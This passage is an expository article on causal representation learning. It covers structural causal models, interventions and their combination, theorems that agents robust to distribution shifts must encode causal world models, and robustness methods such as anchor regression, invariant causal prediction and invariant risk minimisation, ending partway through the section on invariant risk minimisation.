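# Learning causal structure so that neural networks can predict new combinations of interventions

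## Causal models, interventions and what it means to combine them

A causal model describes how the parts of a system affect one another, and therefore how the system would behave if someone changed one of them from outside. Most machine learning works without such a model. A neural network, a program with many adjustable parameters, typically learns to predict one quantity from others using data from a system that nobody intervened on. Statistical theory gives grounds for trusting its predictions only while conditions stay the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe reasonably well. A network trained on those records could forecast births from stork counts and still be wrong about the effect of bringing in more storks, which would not produce more babies.

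One proposed remedy is to learn the process behind each quantity as a separate piece that still works when other pieces change. A user could then change one or more pieces and compute the consequences, even for changes that nobody has tried. The most valuable use would probably be to predict the combined effect of several actions when experiments have tested only one at a time.

### Structural causal models

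The standard formal causal model is the structural causal model (SCM), a set of variables in which each variable has a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for every influence that the model leaves out. Because the noise is random, the mechanism gives a probability for each value of the variable, given the values of its direct causes. The literature also calls this conditional distribution a mechanism. A causal graph shows only which variables directly affect which, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues restrict SCMs to graphs without loops and to noise terms that are independent of one another. If two noise terms were dependent, some variable missing from the model would have to be causing both.

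Here is a small SCM with three variables:

- X := 1 + noise
- M := 2X + noise
- Y := 3M + noise

Each line has its own noise term with mean 0, and the three terms are independent. X could be the dose of a drug, M its concentration in the blood and Y some measured response. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we can't rearrange the line for M into an assignment for X. The graph is X → M → Y. On average X is 1, M is 2 and Y is 6.

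An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms, and its targets are the variables whose mechanisms change. The simplest intervention holds a variable at a chosen value, written do(X = 2) when X is held at 2. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as replacing the target's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged.

| Condition | Equation for X | Equation for M | Equation for Y | Mean of Y |
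|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 + noise | 2X + noise | 3M + noise | 6 |
| do(X = 2) | 2 | 2X + noise | 3M + noise | 12 |
| do(M = 5) | 1 + noise | 5 | 3M + noise | 15 |

Under do(X = 2), the mechanisms for M and Y stay the same, so M averages 4 and Y averages 12. Under do(M = 5), X keeps its mean of 1 because it is upstream of M, but it no longer affects M, and Y averages 15. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) describes a shortcut for linear models, which is to multiply the coefficients along each directed path from the target to the outcome and then add the products. Only one path leads from X to Y, with product 2 × 3 = 6, so moving X from its average of 1 to 2 adds 6 to the mean of Y.

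### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort the questions that a fully specified SCM can answer into seeing, doing and imagining. An observational question (seeing) is about what one measured value implies about another. An interventional question (doing) is about what would happen if someone set a variable to a value. A counterfactual question (imagining) is about what would have happened in the same case if something had been different.

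Observing M = 5 and setting M = 5 have different implications for X in the chain above. Suppose that X and the noise in M are both normally distributed with variance 1. Someone who observes M = 5, well above its average of 2, should raise their best estimate of X from 1 to 2.2, because X was probably high too. Someone who sets M = 5 learns nothing about X, whose mean stays at 1. The mean of Y is 15 in both cases because M and Y have no common cause here.

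When a treatment and an outcome share a common cause, the treatment can be associated with better outcomes even though it makes them worse on average. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Physicians mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this model only resistant patients develop. In the resulting records, 74% of those who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not, because most of those who took it were resistant. A network trained on these records would correctly predict higher survival among patients who took the drug. But giving everyone the drug would result in 25% survival, compared with 40% if nobody got it,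 so the drug lowers average survival by 15 percentage points.

Counterfactuals need more than either of these. Wang and colleagues relay an example in which someone offers $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. Calling tails instead of heads has no effect on average winnings, but a person who called heads and lost would have won $10,000 by calling tails. The counterfactual answer depends on how the coin actually fell, which is the noise in that particular case.

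In one case from the chain, X = 1, M = 1 and Y = 4. The mechanism for M predicts 2, so the noise in M was −1. The mechanism for Y predicts 3, so the noise in Y was +1. Had X been 2 with the same noise, M would have been 4 − 1 = 3 and Y would have been 9 + 1 = 10. This differs from the interventional answer of 12, which is an average over all cases. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a causal graph and its conditional distributions are not enough to calculate the 10, because many different pairings of function and noise give the same conditional distribution.

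In the drug example, the counterfactuals even reverse the conclusion about the physicians. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug, and of the untreated patients who survived, about 90% would have died on it. The physicians were choosing well, although treating everyone would do great harm. No experiment could confirm these figures directly, because no one can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. But predicting what two interventions do together is an interventional question, so it requires averages, not the noise terms for individual cases.

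The distinction between observing and intervening also applies to neural networks that predict the results of actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pushes coloured blocks around a table and a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the robot's action. The prediction is interventional if the training actions were random or, more generally, if no unmeasured factor influenced both the action and the outcome once the current state is known. Every action must also have had some chance of occurring in each state. Otherwise, the model only predicts what tends to follow when the robot happens to take that action.

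### Mechanisms as factors of a distribution

Probability theory offers several ways to write the joint distribution of X, M and Y as a product. The causal way has one factor per mechanism:

P(X, M, Y) = P(X) · P(M | X) · P(Y | M)

In general the joint distribution of all the variables in an SCM with independent noise is the product, over every variable, of the probability of that variable given its direct causes. An intervention that fixes M at 5 removes the factor for M and puts 5 wherever M appears in the others:

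P(X, Y | do(M = 5)) = P(X) · P(Y | M = 5)

This is the truncated factorisation. Observing M = 5 would instead give P(X | M = 5) · P(Y | M = 5), and replacing P(X) with P(X | M = 5) changes the figure for X in the example above from 1 to 2.2. The same rule covers an intervention on any set of variables, dropping one factor per target. Wang and colleagues trace it to Robins in 1986, who called it the g-computation algorithm formula. Other researchers independently rediscovered it and named it the manipulation theorem and the truncation formula.

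A method for predicting the effects of combined interventions has existed in theory for forty years. It requires the correct causal graph, with no unmeasured common causes, and a model of the mechanism for every variable not intervened on that is accurate at whatever inputs the interventions produce. In most applications researchers have neither, and observational data alone generally cannot provide them.

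Real interventions are also messier than do(M = 5), a hard intervention that fixes the value of M and cuts it off from its causes. A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism but may leave the variable dependent on its causes. If a second drug halved absorption, M := X + noise would replace M := 2X + noise. The dose would still affect the concentration, but the mean of M would fall to 1 and the mean of Y to 3. In the factorisation, a new P(M | X) would replace the old one, and no factor would disappear.

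Some interventions fit neither description neatly. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, study interventions that cut a variable off from its causes and then draw its value at random, as a randomised trial does. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, also allow conditional interventions, which set a variable only when its causes meet some condition. Schölkopf and colleagues add uncertain interventions, where the learner does not know which mechanism the intervention changed.

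An environment is a condition under which data are collected, and it differs from other environments by one or more interventions. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues encode each environment as a row with one entry per possible intervention. An entry of 0 means that the intervention is not applied, so the row of all zeros is the baseline. Interventions need not be deliberate. For example, people's tastes drift, and a model can be deployed under conditions that differ from those of its carefully controlled training data. In SCM terms, some mechanism has changed in each case.

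### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Replacing one equation while keeping the rest makes sense only if the other mechanisms stay the same. Under the assumption of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism neither changes the others nor gives information about them. In the drug example, a clinic that starts prescribing higher doses changes P(X), but the body absorbs the drug as before. Knowing exactly how the clinic picks doses also gives no information about absorption. Schölkopf and colleagues formalize this lack of shared information by encoding each mechanism as a string of bits and requiring that compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. The variables themselves can still be dependent, and X, M and Y are strongly correlated in this example.

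Their example from weather stations shows why the assumption is useful. Altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between the two countries. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the physics is the same, but the distribution of altitude at a given temperature is not stable in this way. A model that factors the joint distribution in the causal direction, from altitude to temperature, can therefore reuse the second factor in the other country.

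The assumption can fail. Wang and colleagues give the example of a treatment that changes how patients behave or report the outcome, which changes the equation for the outcome. Whether a mechanism is autonomous in this sense is an empirical question, and writing the system as an SCM does not settle it.

Schölkopf and colleagues add the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that most changes of conditions alter only a few mechanisms. Suppose the mean of X in the chain rises from 1 to 2. In the causal factorisation, only P(X) changes. The same joint distribution can also be factorised backwards, as P(Y) · P(M | Y) · P(X | M), but then all three factors change. Because a small change in the world alters few factors only in the right factorisation, a learner can use the number of factors that change as a clue to which factorisation is right. The hypothesis is stronger than independence,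 since independent mechanisms could all change at once, each for its own reasons, and the hypothesis assumes that this seldom happens. It is an empirical assumption about what usually happens, and it sets no threshold for how many mechanisms count as few. A small rise in temperature that sped up every reaction in a cell would be an exception.

These ideas began in economics. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo represented interventions as changes to a system of equations in 1943, and Strotz and Wold made this explicit in 1960, calling it "wiping out". The computer scientist Judea Pearl connected the equations to graphs after a 1991 lecture in which Peter Spirtes showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. In *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, Pearl (2010) describes the resulting models as a generalisation of the equations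 that econometricians and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. Pearl (2018) later listed seven tasks that he said systems that learn only associations could not do. In 2021, Schölkopf and co-authors set out the programme for neural networks. They observed that most work on causality starts from variables that someone has already chosen, whereas a network often gets raw data such as pixels and must find the variables too. They also argued that a model built from causal modules should need fewer examples in a new setting, since most of the modules would carry over unchanged.

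### Predicting two interventions from each alone

A combination of interventions is two or more interventions applied at once. With two possible interventions there are four environments, written (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) in the switch notation. The task is to predict what happens in (1,1) from data on the other three. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues use the term "intervention generalization" for the wider problem of predicting any environment absent from the data. In Kekić and colleagues' version, the goal is to estimate the average outcome when someone sets all K actions together, given passive data and a separate experiment on each action.

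Predicting the effects of combined interventions is useful because there are often too many combinations to test. Among n possible interventions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 interventions and about 200 million for the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes of a human cell. If combinations can be of any size, ten interventions that are each either on or off already give 1,024 environments. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues consider a laboratory that has disabled several genes one at a time and wants to know what disabling some of them together would do. Kekić and colleagues describe a company that advertises through social media, email and display ads and cannot afford to test every mix.

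Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues explain why an ordinary network trained to map the row of switches straight to the outcome can be unreliable. If no experiment had more than one switch on, the data contain no information about how two switches interact, so the network's prediction for a pair depends on its built-in bias towards some functions over others. That bias might suit the system, but there is no way to check this from the data.

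If each intervention alters a different mechanism and leaves the rest alone, each single-intervention experiment reveals one altered mechanism. To predict the effect of a pair, one puts both altered mechanisms into the model and keeps the others unchanged. A hundred interventions would then need 101 environments, including the baseline, and no experiments on the 4,950 pairs. This works only if the learned mechanisms are correct, and Kekić and colleagues prove that without some restriction on the class of models, even unlimited data on single interventions can fail to determine the joint effect.

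Machine learning has a better-known problem that sounds similar, called compositional generalisation. A network that has seen red cubes and blue balls, for example, should recognise a blue cube. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) defines it as handling a new whole when every input to every component has already occurred in training. In Li's example, the network takes three bits, checks whether the first two differ, and then checks whether that result differs from the third bit. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110. The six still include every input that each step needs for the missing two, so a network that has learned both steps correctly will get those right too.

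Combining interventions differs from combining attributes such as colour and shape in two ways. First, a blue cube comes from the same process as a red one, with different values, but a cell with two disabled genes has a set of mechanisms that no cell in the data has. Second, a mechanism may receive inputs that it never received in the data. Two drugs that each raise a hormone slightly may together push it to a level where the body's response flattens out, and experiments with either drug alone contain no measurements from that range. A network's success with new pairings of colour and shape is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the effect of a double gene knockout.

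## Deciding whether a causal model is needed

Learning a causal model takes experiments, strong assumptions or both, and many neural networks are useful without one. Two theoretical results are the main reasons to think that some tasks still require a causal model. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level of their hierarchy (seeing, doing, imagining) almost never settle every question at a higher level. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent makes good enough decisions under enough changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model from its decisions. Neither result shows that a network must have causal variables and arrows built into it.

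### What data from one level leave open

Suppose that X and Y are each 0 or 1, always match, and equal 1 half the time. In one SCM that fits these data, a fair coin determines X, and Y := X. In another, the coin determines Y, and X := Y. No amount of passive data can distinguish the two. But under do(X = 1), Y is always 1 in the first SCM and is 1 only half the time in the second.

Any joint distribution of two variables X and Y can be factored in either direction, so a causal arrow in either direction can account for it. Setting X = x gives Y the distribution P(Y | X = x) if the arrow runs from X to Y, but leaves Y with the distribution P(Y) if the arrow runs from Y to X. These two distributions differ for at least one value of X whenever X and Y are dependent.

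The general result is the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost all SCMs, some other SCM has the same observational distribution but gives a different answer to an interventional question. Likewise, some other SCM has the same distribution under every intervention but gives a different answer to a counterfactual question. "Almost all" means, roughly, that an SCM picked at random has probability zero of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that the first claim, about interventional questions, has no exceptions.

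Passive data can leave out much of the information needed to predict the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) presents a family of models with n variables in which a description of constant length can cover everything that passive data could ever show, but describing the effects of interventions takes on the order of n² bits. This is a worst case, and the gap may be much smaller in real systems.

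Two SCMs can predict the same results for every intervention but disagree about what would have happened to a particular patient. Suppose that in a medical trial, one fair coin, X, decides whether a patient gets a treatment. A second fair coin, U, stands for everything else about the patient, and Y = 1 means that the patient survives. In one SCM, Y := U, so the treatment does nothing. In the other, Y := X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. Under either SCM, half the patients in each arm survive, and the two also agree on every other intervention. But they disagree about a treated patient who died. If Y := U, then U was 0 and the patient would have died anyway. If Y := X xor U, then U was 1 and the patient would have lived without the treatment. In the xor SCM, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, so a trial of any size would find an average effect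 of zero.

Noise is essential to this example. Ibeling and Icard point out that in a fully deterministic SCM, the results of interventions determine the counterfactuals.

The theorem concerns whole levels of the hierarchy, so a particular question may still have an answer. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) uses the causal graph to characterise exactly which interventional questions observational data can answer and which counterfactual questions experiments can answer. In the earlier drug example, suppose that the records include blood pressure and that physicians considered nothing else about the patient when prescribing. An analyst could then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, average the differences over all patients, and correctly conclude that the drug lowers survival. To know that this comparison is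 valid, the analyst would need part of the causal graph but not every mechanism.

Richens and Everitt give several reasons why the theorem doesn't show that good decisions require a causal model. Acting well requires answers to only some interventional questions. Agents often act while they learn, so their data include interventions. Neural networks also have many inductive biases, most of which no causal graph could express. These biases might be enough to find good policies in a given task. Assuming they aren't would presuppose that a causal model is needed, so Richens and Everitt look for a proof that doesn't restrict how the agent learns.

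### Reconstructing a causal model from good decisions

The set-up has environment variables, a decision D and a utility U, a known function of its direct causes. The agent observes some of the environment variables and follows a policy π, a rule that gives a decision for each observation. The policy's regret is how much lower its expected utility is than that of the best possible policy.

The environment then changes through local interventions, each of which applies a function to a variable's value that depends on no other variable. Examples are fixing a value, adding a constant and swapping 0 with 1. Soft interventions in general are not local, because they can make one variable depend on another. If Y already caused X, making Y depend on X would create a loop, so one would have to know the graph before deciding which changes were possible. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which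 choose among several local interventions at random with set probabilities. Let Σ be the set of all such mixtures and π_σ the agent's policy under the change σ.

Theorem 1 covers agents that always choose optimally. For almost all decision problems of this kind, the best policies for every σ in Σ determine the causal graph G and the joint distribution P of all the variables that affect U, directly or indirectly, including those the agent never observes. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, as when a variable alters the spread of another quantity without altering the expected utility of any decision.

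Theorem 2 allows mistakes. Suppose that for every σ in Σ the agent's regret is at most δ:

E[U; π_σ] ≥ E[U; best policy under σ] − δ

Then the policies determine an approximate model P′ whose conditional probabilities satisfy

|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

Here γ(0) = 0, and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The reconstructed graph can omit weak arrows but contains no false ones.

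Theorem 3 is the converse. Someone with the correct causal model, including all common causes, can find the best policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the modelled variables. If the model's conditional probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε.

The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a painkiller without knowing whether the patient has disease X or disease Y. Giving the painkiller has a utility of +1 if the patient has Y and −1 otherwise, and withholding it has a utility of 0. When X is absent, 80% of patients have Y. An observer knows the utilities and can watch the doctor's decisions, but does not know the 80% figure.

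If an intervention cures X in everyone, the painkiller is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the doctor gives it. If an intervention cures both diseases, the painkiller is worth −1, and the doctor withholds it. Now mix the two, curing only X with probability q and both diseases with probability 1 − q. The average value of the painkiller is

0.6q − (1 − q) = 1.6q − 1

which is positive only when q is above 0.625. The observer tries many values of q, sees the doctor switch at 0.625, and solves backwards to get 80%. Repeating the procedure with X present in everyone gives the probability of Y in that case, and if the two probabilities differ, X affects Y. For larger systems, the proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back to their causes, using the mechanisms already found to isolate each new one.

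A doctor with regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, so the observer's estimate would fall between 73% and 89%. Theorem 2 bounds this kind of error.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated the agent by computing the better decision and choosing at random whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. With a bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. So the method works even when the agent's decisions are fairly far from optimal, at least with two variables and a known utility function. The experiment did not test whether any trained network satisfies the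 theorem's conditions.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem applies only if the decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility. Image labelling meets this condition, because the label doesn't change what the image shows, but most control problems don't. The theorem also requires that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment, because an agent with such a policy would have nothing to adapt to.

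The agent must also keep its regret low under every mixture of local interventions on all the environment variables. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model, but their theorems don't establish how much. This condition matters most for predicting combinations of interventions, because Σ includes interventions on several variables at once. An agent that meets the condition can already handle combinations, so the theorem doesn't show how to predict them from single-intervention data.

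It does imply that some training data can't be enough. Suppose a network learns to predict a label from a feature, using passive data. If the data fit both directions of causation, as in the coin example where X and Y match, no training method can guarantee low regret under all shifts in the feature and the label. If one could, the network's policies would reveal the causal direction, which the data don't determine. Unlabelled examples from the new conditions can help, because a change in the label's distribution alters the feature's distribution only if the label causes the feature.

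The theorems also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the task easier, so whatever the agent needs to know in this case, it also needs to know when it has to work out the shift itself. Working out the shift is a separate problem, and sometimes impossible. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that starts landing heads 75% of the time. Half the tails may have become heads, or all the tails may have become heads and half the heads tails. Both changes produce the same new distribution. Their planner keeps a probability for each combination of hidden state and possible shift, and updates these after every observation. They prove that this preserves a mathematical property on which standard planning algorithms rely. However, the planner is given a causal model rather than having to learn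 one.

Richens and Everitt use "has learned" to mean that someone could extract the causal model from the agent's policies. A lookup table with the best decision for every shift would meet this definition. The theorem does not imply that a network represents causal variables internally, or that anyone could find them by inspecting it. It supports the need for causal information, but only weakly supports using an explicitly causal architecture. Whether agents and language models acquire this information from ordinary training is an empirical question.

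### Agents whose actions change their environment

Later work relaxes several of these conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to decisions that affect the environment, such as those of a factory robot that transforms the products it handles. The paper's algorithm for extracting the causal model still requires access to optimal policies, but it can use causal facts that are already known. The paper also identifies conditions under which one robust agent's policies are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

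Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to shifts with competence at many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Goals can require up to n steps in sequence, and the agent's chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability p with an error of at most

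√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error is at most about 0.075.

The proof again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. The agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as getting from s to s′ at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and the value of k at which its choice switches shows how often the transition succeeds. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes (n = 1) need not contain any information about these probabilities. Even a far-sighted agent can make large relative errors about the probabilities of rare transitions.

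Requiring an agent to be good at every goal is unrealistic. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, it will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For the same p, δ and n as above, their bound on the error is about 0.037. But their certification algorithm checks the agent against the true transition probability, which it takes as an input, so it can't by itself reveal an unknown environment.

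*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of uniform competence with one on average regret over a set of test goals. Nayebi calls the results selection theorems because good performance on the tests selects for certain information in the agent. They also cover agents that act partly at random. Each test is a bet between two opposite outcomes. If one outcome has a 75% chance, an agent that bets on the other with probability w has a regret of 2w/3, measured as a share of the best possible success rate. A regret of 10% therefore means that the agent bets wrongly 15% of the time. Errors on nearly even bets add little regret, so low regret barely limits how often the agent makes them.

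When the agent can't see the full state, Nayebi proves the weaker result that its memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets. We can't necessarily recover the underlying transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track a distinction that none of its goals depend on.

These world models contain less than a full causal model. Nayebi shows that P(s′ | s, a) answers interventional questions if choosing an action amounts to intervening. But even a perfect agent's policy generally doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions, for the same reason as in the xor trial. He also notes that transition probabilities need not reveal how variables within the same state affect one another. This limits how much world models can help with combining interventions. A world model can predict the result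 of pushing one block and then another by applying the two transitions in order, but it doesn't specify the result of pushing both at once unless that is one of the actions it covers.

### Matching the model to the question

In practice, the choice depends on what someone intends to do with the answer and on which data already exist.

| Question | Level | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients will survive if physicians keep prescribing as they do now? | Seeing | A network trained on past records |
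| How many would survive if everyone got the drug? | Doing | A randomised trial, or records plus enough of the causal graph |
| What would two drugs do together, given a trial of each alone? | Doing | The learned mechanisms, or an assumption about how the effects combine |
| Would this patient have lived without the drug? | Imagining | An SCM with its functions and noise terms |

Prediction is enough when the decision doesn't affect the quantity of interest and conditions stay the same. A hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need next week can use a purely statistical forecast, even one based on correlations that no one understands. If conditions might change, the hospital has to decide which changes matter and how much error it can accept in the worst of them.

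An interventional question, where an action affects the outcome, doesn't always require a causal model. If someone has already randomised the action in the relevant population, a network trained on the results can predict its effect directly. The case for a causal model is much stronger when the data don't include the intervention, such as an untested pair of drugs or gene knockouts. Even then, a model with a simpler assumption, such as that the separate effects add up, might predict just as well.

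Counterfactuals matter for deciding whether a treatment harmed a particular patient or who was to blame for an accident, but a laboratory doesn't need them to choose which two genes to disable next.

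## Stating which changes a predictor must withstand

A hospital's model for predicting which patients will die may need to keep working when the mix of patients changes, a laboratory recalibrates its machines or doctors adopt a new treatment. No model can withstand every change, because the link between a patient's condition and their survival could change in any way. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless it states which changes it covers.

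Robustness under intervention is bounded error, or bounded loss of utility, across a stated set of interventions. The regret-bound theorems used loss of utility, but for a predictor it is simpler to use error. Let f be a predictor of Y from features X, and let Σ be the set of interventions, including the option of changing nothing. The worst-case risk of f is

R_Σ(f) = the largest value of E_σ[(Y − f(X))²] over all σ in Σ

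where E_σ is the average under intervention σ. The best predictor for Σ is the one with the lowest worst-case risk, and a different Σ can have a different best predictor.

### One system, two predictors

Take an SCM with three variables and independent, normally distributed noise:

- C := noise with variance 1
- Y := C + noise with variance 1
- E := Y + noise with variance 0.1

All the noise terms have mean 0. Y could be the severity of a disease, C a risk factor and E a blood marker that the disease raises.

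The best prediction of Y from C alone is C, with a mean squared error of 1, the variance of the noise in Y. Because E measures Y ten times as precisely as C does, the best prediction from both is (C + 10E)/11, with an error of 1/11, or about 0.09.

Now suppose that someone fixes the marker at 5, perhaps with a drug that acts on the marker and not on the disease. The prediction from both variables becomes (C + 50)/11, and its error is

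Y − (C + 50)/11 = (10/11)C + noise − 50/11

The mean square of this is 0.83 + 1 + 20.66, or about 22.5. The predictor that uses only C still has an error of 1, because do(E = 5) changes neither C nor Y. Even under do(E = 0), which holds the marker at its usual average, the predictor that uses E has an error of 1.83, because it relies heavily on a marker that no longer carries any information.

| Condition | Error using C alone | Error using C and E |
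|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 1 | 0.09 |
| do(C = 5) | 1 | 0.09 |
| Add 0.5 to E | 1 | 0.30 |
| do(E = 5) | 1 | 22.5 |
| Add 3 to Y's equation | 10 | 0.17 |
| Add 30 to Y's equation | 901 | 7.5 |

If Σ contains only interventions on C, the predictor that uses both variables is better, because the distribution of Y given C and E stays the same. If Σ includes do(E = 5), the predictor that uses only C is better. Changing Y's mechanism makes both predictors inaccurate, and their errors have no bound as the change grows. The error of the causal predictor, which uses only C, increases more, because E still reflects the new values of Y and C does not.

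*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) restates the standard theorem in favour of causal predictors. If Σ contains every hard intervention on the variables other than Y, then the mechanism for Y has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. In the example above, if a linear predictor gives E any weight, setting E to a huge value makes the error huge. Setting C to a huge value does the same if the predictor multiplies C by anything other than 1. Only the prediction C has a bounded error. The theorem assumes that the features include all the direct causes of Y and that nothing alters Y's mechanism.

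Σ must also specify which interventions can happen together. Suppose a predictor gives weight w to each of two effects of Y, and an intervention can add s to either. One intervention alone adds w²s² to the mean squared error. Both together add (2ws)² = 4w²s², twice the sum of the separate increases, so testing each intervention alone can understate their combined effect. A predictor that uses only the direct causes of Y avoids this problem because its error is the same under any combination of interventions on variables other than Y. However, it requires the values of those causes after the interventions. Forecasting Y before the interventions also requires knowing the mechanisms that determine those causes.

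### Bounded shifts and anchor regression

Few real changes are as extreme as those the theorem allows. If an intervention adds s to E, the predictor that uses both variables has an error of 0.09 + 0.83s², so it beats the causal predictor when s is between about −1.05 and 1.05.

A compromise can beat both. The prediction (1 − w)C + wE has an error of

(1 − w)² + 0.1w² + w²s²

If shifts can be as large as S in either direction, the best weight on E is w = 1/(1.1 + S²). For S = 1, the weight is 0.48 and the worst-case error is 0.52, compared with 0.92 for the original predictor and 1 for the causal one. For S = 3, the weight falls to 0.10 and the worst-case error rises to 0.90, only slightly better than ignoring E.

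Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 2021) finds this sort of compromise without a causal graph. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a balance between using every available variable and using only the causal ones. The method needs an anchor, a variable that drives the shifts and that nothing else in the system affects, such as an environment label. It splits the squared prediction error into the part the anchor explains and the part it doesn't, multiplies the explained part by a number γ, and minimises the total. With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression.

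Suppose the training data come equally from two environments, one that adds 1 to E and one that subtracts 1. The environment explains w² of the error, so anchor regression minimises (1 − w)² + 0.1w² + γw². This equals the worst-case error for shifts in E of up to √γ, so setting γ = 9 protects against shifts three times as large as any in the data. But if E never shifted during training, the anchor would explain none of the error that comes from E, and no value of γ would help. The user also has to choose γ, which amounts to guessing how large future shifts will be.

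### Testing which predictors are invariant

Without a causal graph, one can look for sets of predictors whose relationship with Y is the same in every environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction:

1. Collect data from several environments, none of which alters Y's own mechanism.
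2. For each subset of the candidate predictors, fit one regression to the pooled data.
3. Test whether the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values, have the same distribution in every environment. If they don't, reject the subset.
4. Output the predictors that belong to every accepted subset.

The full set of direct causes should pass the test with a probability that the user sets in advance. When it does, every variable that the final step outputs is a direct cause. The procedure may miss some causes, though, and it doesn't learn the rest of the graph.

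In the example with C, Y and E, the outcome depends on what differs between the environments:

| Subset | Only C shifts | Only E shifts |
|---|---|---|
| No predictors | Rejected | Accepted |
| C | Accepted | Accepted |
| E | Rejected | Rejected |
| C and E | Accepted | Rejected |

If only E shifts, only {C} and the empty set pass. They have no variable in common, so the procedure outputs nothing. If only C shifts, it correctly outputs C. If some environments shift C and others shift E, only {C} passes.

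*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, by Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), notes that in practice the output is often empty or includes only a few of the causes, because the environments are too similar or because Y shares an unmeasured cause with its predictors. A partial output can also be unsafe for prediction. If Y has two causes and only one shifts in training, the procedure outputs just that one, and a predictor that uses it alone will have unbounded error when the other cause shifts.

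*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends the method to other kinds of outcome, including survival times, and applies it to hospital records of seriously ill patients. The environments are groups of patients with different numbers of other diseases. The set of all predictors fails the invariance test, and every set that passes includes both age and cancer. These are plausible causes of death, but the analysis assumes that a patient's other diseases don't affect survival directly, which is hard to believe.

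### Invariant risk minimisation and how it fails

Choosing subsets makes no sense for images, because no single pixel causes anything of interest. It is also slow, because each additional candidate doubles the number of subsets. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in which a neural network learns its own features instead. One part of the network turns the raw input into features, and a second part predicts Y from them. Training minimises the total error over all environments, on the condition that the second part is the best possible predictor for those features in each environment. The hope is that features whose relationship to Y changes between environments will violate this condition, so the network will drop them.

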